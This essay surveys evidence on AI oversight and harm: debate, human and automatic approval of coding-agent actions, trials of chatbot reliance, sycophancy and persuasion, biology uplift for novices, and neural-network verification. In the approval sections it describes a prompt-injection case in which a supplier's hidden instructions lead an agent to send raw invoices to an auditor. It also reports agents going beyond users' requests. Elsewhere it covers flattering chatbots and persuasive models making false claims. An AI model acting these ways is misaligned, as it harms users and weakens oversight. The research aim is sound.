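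*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 rather than on stories. Judges were 10% more accurate after hearing two AI debaters than after hearing one adviser. The benefit was much smaller for judges who began with sceptical views about the pandemic, which is a concern if debate is supposed to correct people who are wrong.

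The positive results for debate come mostly from questions whose answer is in a text the debaters can quote, where an honest debater who can produce the decisive sentence has a large advantage. But whether an agent should delete a folder often depends on facts about the owner's wishes that neither debater can quote. Debate also takes the judge minutes per question, so it suits a few important decisions better than the hundreds of small ones an agent makes in a day.

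### People who approve agents' requests

Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people were reading the requests.

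Researchers paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is the approval fatigue that Gekker and colleagues warned about.

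The result was convenient for Anthropic, which was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, and people may take more care with their own files. Still, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who is sceptical of some of Anthropic's other security results, accepts this one in his comments on the change (2026).

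Outside the laboratory, many users no longer review what agents do. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

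More information on the approval screen does help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a case like the email agent's. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen design, each judged 12 requests.

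| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

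Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance because so few people took part. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than any real user would see, and research on rare targets suggests that these reviewers were unusually alert. Even so, they approved about one unsafe request in four with the best screen.

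A better display can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it used conspicuous green ticks to mark requirements as met, including some that the agent had not met.

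### Plans, fewer requests and automatic checks

Reviewing a plan takes more judgement than approving a single command, and users seem to exercise it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Programmers also prefer occasional check-ins. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted them at key milestones. But the 39% rejection rate does not show that people catch dangerous plans, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point. And in the invoice example, the trouble begins after the user has approved a good plan.

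Reviewers who receive fewer requests should have more attention for each one. A mathematical model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this: if reviewers tire, a system that refers every action to them can be less safe than one that refers only some. The best experiment on the question is less encouraging.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer flagged. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

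People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Those with an AI reviewer blocked 54%, and those who wrote standing rules blocked 40%. The AI reviewer had flagged all seven excessive actions, but people approved nearly half of them anyway. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most decisions. When they were asked later, they said yes more often than the other groups, perhaps because having written the rules made them feel protected.

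Some of these people may have wanted what the agent offered. Nearly everyone approved its call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had requested it. That explanation is less convincing for letting the agent read bank transactions, which 35% approved in the first group and 65% of those asked approved in the third. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one.

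The remaining option is to let software decide. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second model to approve or block each risky action. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so the commentary cannot sway its decision. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that people saw. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so if both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped only 89.6%.

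The check did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. An early version missed 17% of them and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic found that the check had usually identified the danger in the missed cases but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's saved history. Some of the 52 cases were collected only because an employee had refused the action, so the set includes mistakes that people caught.

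Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison agrees that automatic checks are better than constant confirmation, but he wants more independent testing and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

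### Is human oversight mostly nominal?

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene in time only if they know what an AI system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They say companies often provide the button without meeting these conditions, and the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others caused. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial products with 21 research proposals and finds that users of the products often have to choose between too many permission requests and an automatic reviewer over which they have little control.

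Defenders of human oversight can reply that it shouldn't be measured by whether people approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% for the most experienced. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the work. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the figures show that people are paying attention, but not that they would notice something dangerous.

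The stronger reply comes from experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, changing the approval screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied fixed 28% of silent faults in their first round and 51% in their second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain part of that rise. Either way, people's ability to catch mistakes can change, and a company that blames its users for inattention has often designed the conditions that caused it.

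Critics of human review have the stronger case on routine requests. A person who clicks through dozens of technical commands a day stops few dangerous ones, and software already does that job better. Human review is easier to defend for a small number of consequential decisions, where the screen shows what will change and the reviewer knows the subject. Even there, the evidence comes from short sessions with frequent errors and nothing at stake. Airports test their screeners more realistically, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray display during ordinary shifts and recording who notices. An AI company could test its reviewers the same way by inserting harmless fake requests, at a rate closer to one in a thousand than one in two.

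## What have experiments on people shown about harm from AI?

AI can harm people even when it makes no mistake that a reviewer could have caught. For example, a chatbot may encourage its user in a quarrel, or do so much of the work that the user never learns how to do it. It may also help someone who wants to hurt others.

Harm from AI depends on what people ask, what they make of the answers and what they would have done without AI, so tests of a model alone cannot measure it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave language models ten descriptions of medical problems, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers gave the same cases to 1,298 people, most of whom could consult one of the models. The people who had a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better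 than the rest, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

Suppose a survey shows that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A randomised trial avoids this problem, because participants do not choose their own group.

What a trial tests depends on its comparison group. A warm chatbot might seem harmful compared with a less warm one, but not compared with an evening on social media. Researchers also need to choose the outcome in advance, because if they measure twenty outcomes, they will probably find a difference in one of them by chance. The better trials register the chosen outcome publicly.

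*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a chatbot identifies the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of what the chatbot and the user then say. Users steer conversations, and those who steer them towards a painful subject may differ from other people in ways that also affect the outcome.

A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. This depends on the confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A narrow interval around zero is evidence that any effect is small, while a wide interval mostly shows that the trial was too small to tell.

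### Emotional reliance

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On a five-point scale of dependence on the chatbot, people with the engaging voice finished about a tenth of a point lower than people who typed.

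More alarmingly, people in the trial who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation, with the same ambiguity as the survey. The voice result is also uncertain, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, and the engaging voice itself led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). The adjustment may therefore hide part of the voice's effect. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

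In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, with jokes and claims of feelings. They made all five from one model by varying the strength of a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

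At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cool one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

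None of this measurably changed people's mental health. The difference in emotional health between the friendly and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This null result is informative because even the ends of the interval are tiny. But it describes average adults over one month, and provides little evidence about people in crisis, who feature in the lawsuits against chatbot companies.

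The trial also tested withholding the model's memory of earlier conversations as a possible remedy, but this made little difference. A cooler manner did reduce attachment, and people liked the cooler versions more as the weeks passed. However, about 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

OpenAI, whose staff helped run the first trial, added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests in October 2025. By then it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so it is unclear how much the research influenced this decision.

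### Flattery and political persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a model about a quarrel from their own lives, and the model either took their side or disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those whose model took their side felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

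These are intentions people stated just after one conversation, and nobody checked whether the quarrels lasted longer. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so some of the one-point difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery making them surer of themselves.

Cheng and colleagues used invented quarrels to test two ways of reducing the effect of flattery. Using a plainer, more machine-like tone did not weaken the effect, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI, although they trusted that advice less than advice supposedly from a person.

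Flattery affects political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts hardened people's views and validation made the conversation enjoyable, so a company might be able to keep the pleasant tone while presenting both sides. This would go against users' preferences, since people chose the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased.

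In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, but it did so after users complained, months before either group published its experiments.

Other experiments have tested how far models can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Views of well-known candidates may be harder to shift. In an experiment discussed in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald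 Trump before the 2024 US election. Support moved by nearly four points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

People persuaded by accurate facts may be better off, so persuasion is not in itself a harm. But in the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people could hardly tell when a conversation contained more false claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

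That study compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This limit is the most effective remedy in any of these trials, but those with the most to gain from a persuasive model, such as political campaigners and fraudsters, have no reason to adopt it.

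Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

Even a short-lived effect matters if people act on it straight away. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies that measure only opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and all these participants were paid to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

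### Loss of skill

The evidence on skill is thinner. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of clinicians, examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Relying on the software may have dulled their attention, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

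*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 programmers were asked to complete tasks using a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. The trial covered a single session and measured a failure to learn, which may work differently from losing an existing skill. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

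*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot than pupils who had practised without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both added tutoring modes to their chatbots in 2025, but demand from schools could explain that as well as research does.

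### Help for would-be misusers

AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models' knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

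Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

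Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and these models, but it does not show that AI was useless to novices.

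The models may have helped less than their test scores suggested because, as the transcripts show, they often supplied wrong DNA sequences or reagents, which a novice has little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because careful handwork is easier to learn by watching.

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do. But a real attacker might have more time or a trained accomplice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

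Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests, so their result concerns what the models could contribute without that protection. They did not test a remedy. Companies had already acted before the result appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

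### When the model is older than the result

The laboratory trial began on June 26, 2025, with participants using models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, and by the middle of that year Hackenburg and his colleagues were publishing persuasion results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. As of December 2026, companies have replaced the trial's models several times, so anyone who now cites it as evidence that AI gives novices little help is describing older models.

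Some parts of the result will become outdated sooner than others. Newer models may well make fewer errors in DNA sequences, which would remove one obstacle participants faced, but better written advice helps less with poor manual skill. People are also getting more practice at asking models for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Researchers could run trials faster, but this works only where the harm develops quickly. A persuasion experiment takes each participant about 15 minutes, so researchers can test a new model within weeks of its release. Attachment and laboratory skill take longer to develop, and a two-day trial would be too short to measure either. The laboratory sessions took eight weeks, but almost six more months passed before the paper appeared. Researchers could shorten that second period by publishing the main result first and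 the detailed analysis later.

Researchers could also repeat the same trial with each generation of models, keeping the tasks, recruitment and comparison group fixed and bringing in new novices each time. Even if every result were slightly out of date, the series would show how fast the risk was growing. The persuasion studies show why the design has to stay fixed. AI's measured effect was larger in 2026 than in 2025, but the debaters picked the issues in the later study, so the rise may have little to do with better models.

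Repeating these experiments takes a lot of time and money. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and the safety researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues named money, time and access to participants among the main barriers to studying people.

Simulating users with a second language model would be far cheaper, and researchers could run thousands of conversations on the day a model comes out. The evidence is mixed on whether simulated users behave enough like real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to predict how people would respond in 70 survey experiments, and the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (*r* = 0.85). But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the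 real participants, and their conversations did not predict where real people would go wrong.

This is probably because most survey experiments measure the average reaction to a fixed text, while a simulated user in a conversation also has to leave out things a real person would, such as a symptom that someone who is worried forgets to mention. Language models tend to be more complete and orderly than that. Simulated users are therefore more useful for deciding which models to test on people first than for declaring a model safe. They cannot yet replace a month-long study of how people grow attached to a chatbot, and they cannot reproduce the mistakes people make with their hands in a lab, such as spoiling a cell culture.

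## Can a neural network be proved to behave safely?

A proof about a neural network, unlike a test result, would cover every input in a stated range and remain valid until the weights changed.

The property researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a given size alters the network's decision. Suppose a network *f* gives each possible answer *i* a score *fᵢ*(*x*) and picks the answer with the highest score. The network is robust at the input *x* if

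*for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)*

Here *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and *x′* is an altered version of it. The expression ‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list, and *ε* is the limit on that change. "Argmax" picks the answer with the highest score.

The formula compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network that misclassifies a photograph can still be robust around it. The formula also covers the neighbourhood of only one input, so a claim about 10,000 photographs needs 10,000 proofs.

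### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
*h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)
*y* = *h₁* − 0.5*h₂*

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network's answer is "yes" when *y* is positive. At *x₁* = 1.0 and *x₂* = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5 and *y* is 0.25, so the answer is yes. Could the answer change if each input varied by up to 0.1?

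The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each quantity in turn. Since *x₁* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x₂* between 0.4 and 0.6, *x₁* − *x₂* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does *x₁* + *x₂* − 1. The lowest possible *y* seems to be 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05, and the highest 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. This range includes negative numbers, so the method does not prove that the answer stays yes.

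No permitted input gives −0.05, because that would require *h₁* to be 0.3, which needs *x₁* = 0.9, and *h₂* to be 0.7, which needs *x₁* = 1.1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same *x₁*. A better method keeps track of the linear relations. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the range and change nothing, so *y* = 0.5*x₁* − 1.5*x₂* + 0.5. This is lowest at *x₁* = 0.9 and *x₂* = 0.6, where *y* = 0.05, so the answer is always yes.

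A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound because it never reports that *y* is positive when it isn't, but incomplete because it can fail to confirm a true property, as it did here. Testing can settle a question only by finding a counterexample. For instance, if the inputs could vary by 0.2, a tester might try *x₁* = 0.8 and *x₂* = 0.7 and get *y* = −0.15.

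### Exact solvers

The example was easy because neither ReLU could switch off. In a larger network many ReLUs might be on or off depending on the input, and each combination gives a different linear formula. With 50 such ReLUs there could be more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

Exact solvers search these combinations without listing them all. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the solver receives the network as a set of constraints, together with the negation of the property to be proved. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. These methods are complete but slow on large networks.

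There is a theoretical reason why verification is slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem of verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast way of always finding one when one exists would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One member of that class is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If true is written as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in the only case that breaks this condition, when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 0 in every other case. A network can contain one such unit for each condition, plus a few more to detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Finding an input that keeps all these units at zero is then equivalent to solving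 the 3-SAT problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. In a 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 test questions even for networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### Bound propagation with branching

The most successful verifiers extend the linear method from the worked example. When a ReLU's input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, they bound the ReLU above and below with straight lines. The upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), and the lower can be any line *az* with *a* between 0 and 1. The verifier carries these lines through the network to get a lower bound on the final score, and adjusts the values of *a* to make that bound as tight as it can.

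The lines are only approximations. If *z* ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0. When such errors leave the bound too loose, the verifier branches, splitting the problem into easier cases. In the worked example, even interval arithmetic succeeds after the range of *x₁* is cut into thirds, because the lower bounds on *y* in the three parts are about 0.017, 0.05 and 0.083. In larger networks, verifiers often split on a ReLU instead, with one case where it is on and one where it is off. Each level of splitting can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially.

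### Randomised smoothing

A third method does not analyse the inside of the network at all. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019, a program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the top answer comes up with probability *p*, greater than one half, then no change smaller than

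*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the returned answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the inverse of the normal distribution, the number of standard deviations below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.64.

*R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, not the largest single change. A small colour image might consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If a change of 0.64 by this measure is spread evenly over all of them, each number changes by about 0.012, or about three of the usual 256 brightness levels.

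Smoothing works for networks of any size, as long as it is practical to run them many times for each decision. But the guarantee applies to the majority answer, not the network's own answer, and a certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates *p* from samples.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

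The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branching. It settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Advice follows stated rules | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
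| Classifies images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the class | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Classifies images into 200 types | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes do not change the class | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not change the class | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

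Other questions covered power grids, drone controllers and the remaining life of aircraft parts.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the type of network and the question as well as on size, so proving something about a network with 138 million parameters is less impressive than it sounds. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16 but were harder for the winner to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply quantities together in ways that straight lines approximate badly. The organisers had also removed the easy questions from the transformer test, whereas some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change.

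A network that is easy to verify may be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most provably robust of these networks classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255. When the limit rose to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

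Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. This test could hardly have exposed an error, because its makers had removed most of the images with counterexamples, though the result may still be a real advance. Rounding is another source of error, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Relying on a proof therefore means trusting the verifier that produced it. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

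The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions without a wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Coding agents can evidently build a competitive verifier quickly, which should help the field, but verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Avoiding aircraft collisions

The best-known safety-critical test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid another. Each has 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Unlike robustness, the properties to be proved specify what the network should advise. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

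Ten such rules, four of them applied to every network, require 186 checks. In the original verification, each check took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed every check within the 116-second limit. They proved that the rule held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. These counterexamples are a good argument for verification because each identifies a specific situation in which a network breaks a rule.

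Each of the 139 proofs covers a single piece of advice in a limited range of situations, and assumes that the five inputs are correct. The proofs do not show that aircraft using these networks would never collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and on what the network advises next. Some tools can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls over a period of time, but they also need an accurate model of the vehicle.

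### Attempts on language models

The most ambitious idea is to work out how a model performs a task and use that understanding to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could prove each model's accuracy by running it on all of them. The accuracy averaged 99.92%. But this kind of proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of inputs grows rapidly with the size of the task.

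Gross and colleagues then examined the models' internal workings and found that the models gave more attention, or weight in the calculation, to larger numbers and copied the numbers that received it. They used the models' structure to show that if a model is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on many others. This proof needed about four million times less computation and still guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Even shorter proofs were possible, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%.

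The guarantees weakened because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues replaced several parts of a model with simpler approximations, each with a small error. In practice these errors mostly cancelled out, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to allow for all of them adding up. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Larger models have many more layers in which errors can build up.

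Writing each proof by hand was another bottleneck. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate such proofs automatically, using a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for some individual layers but not for the whole model.

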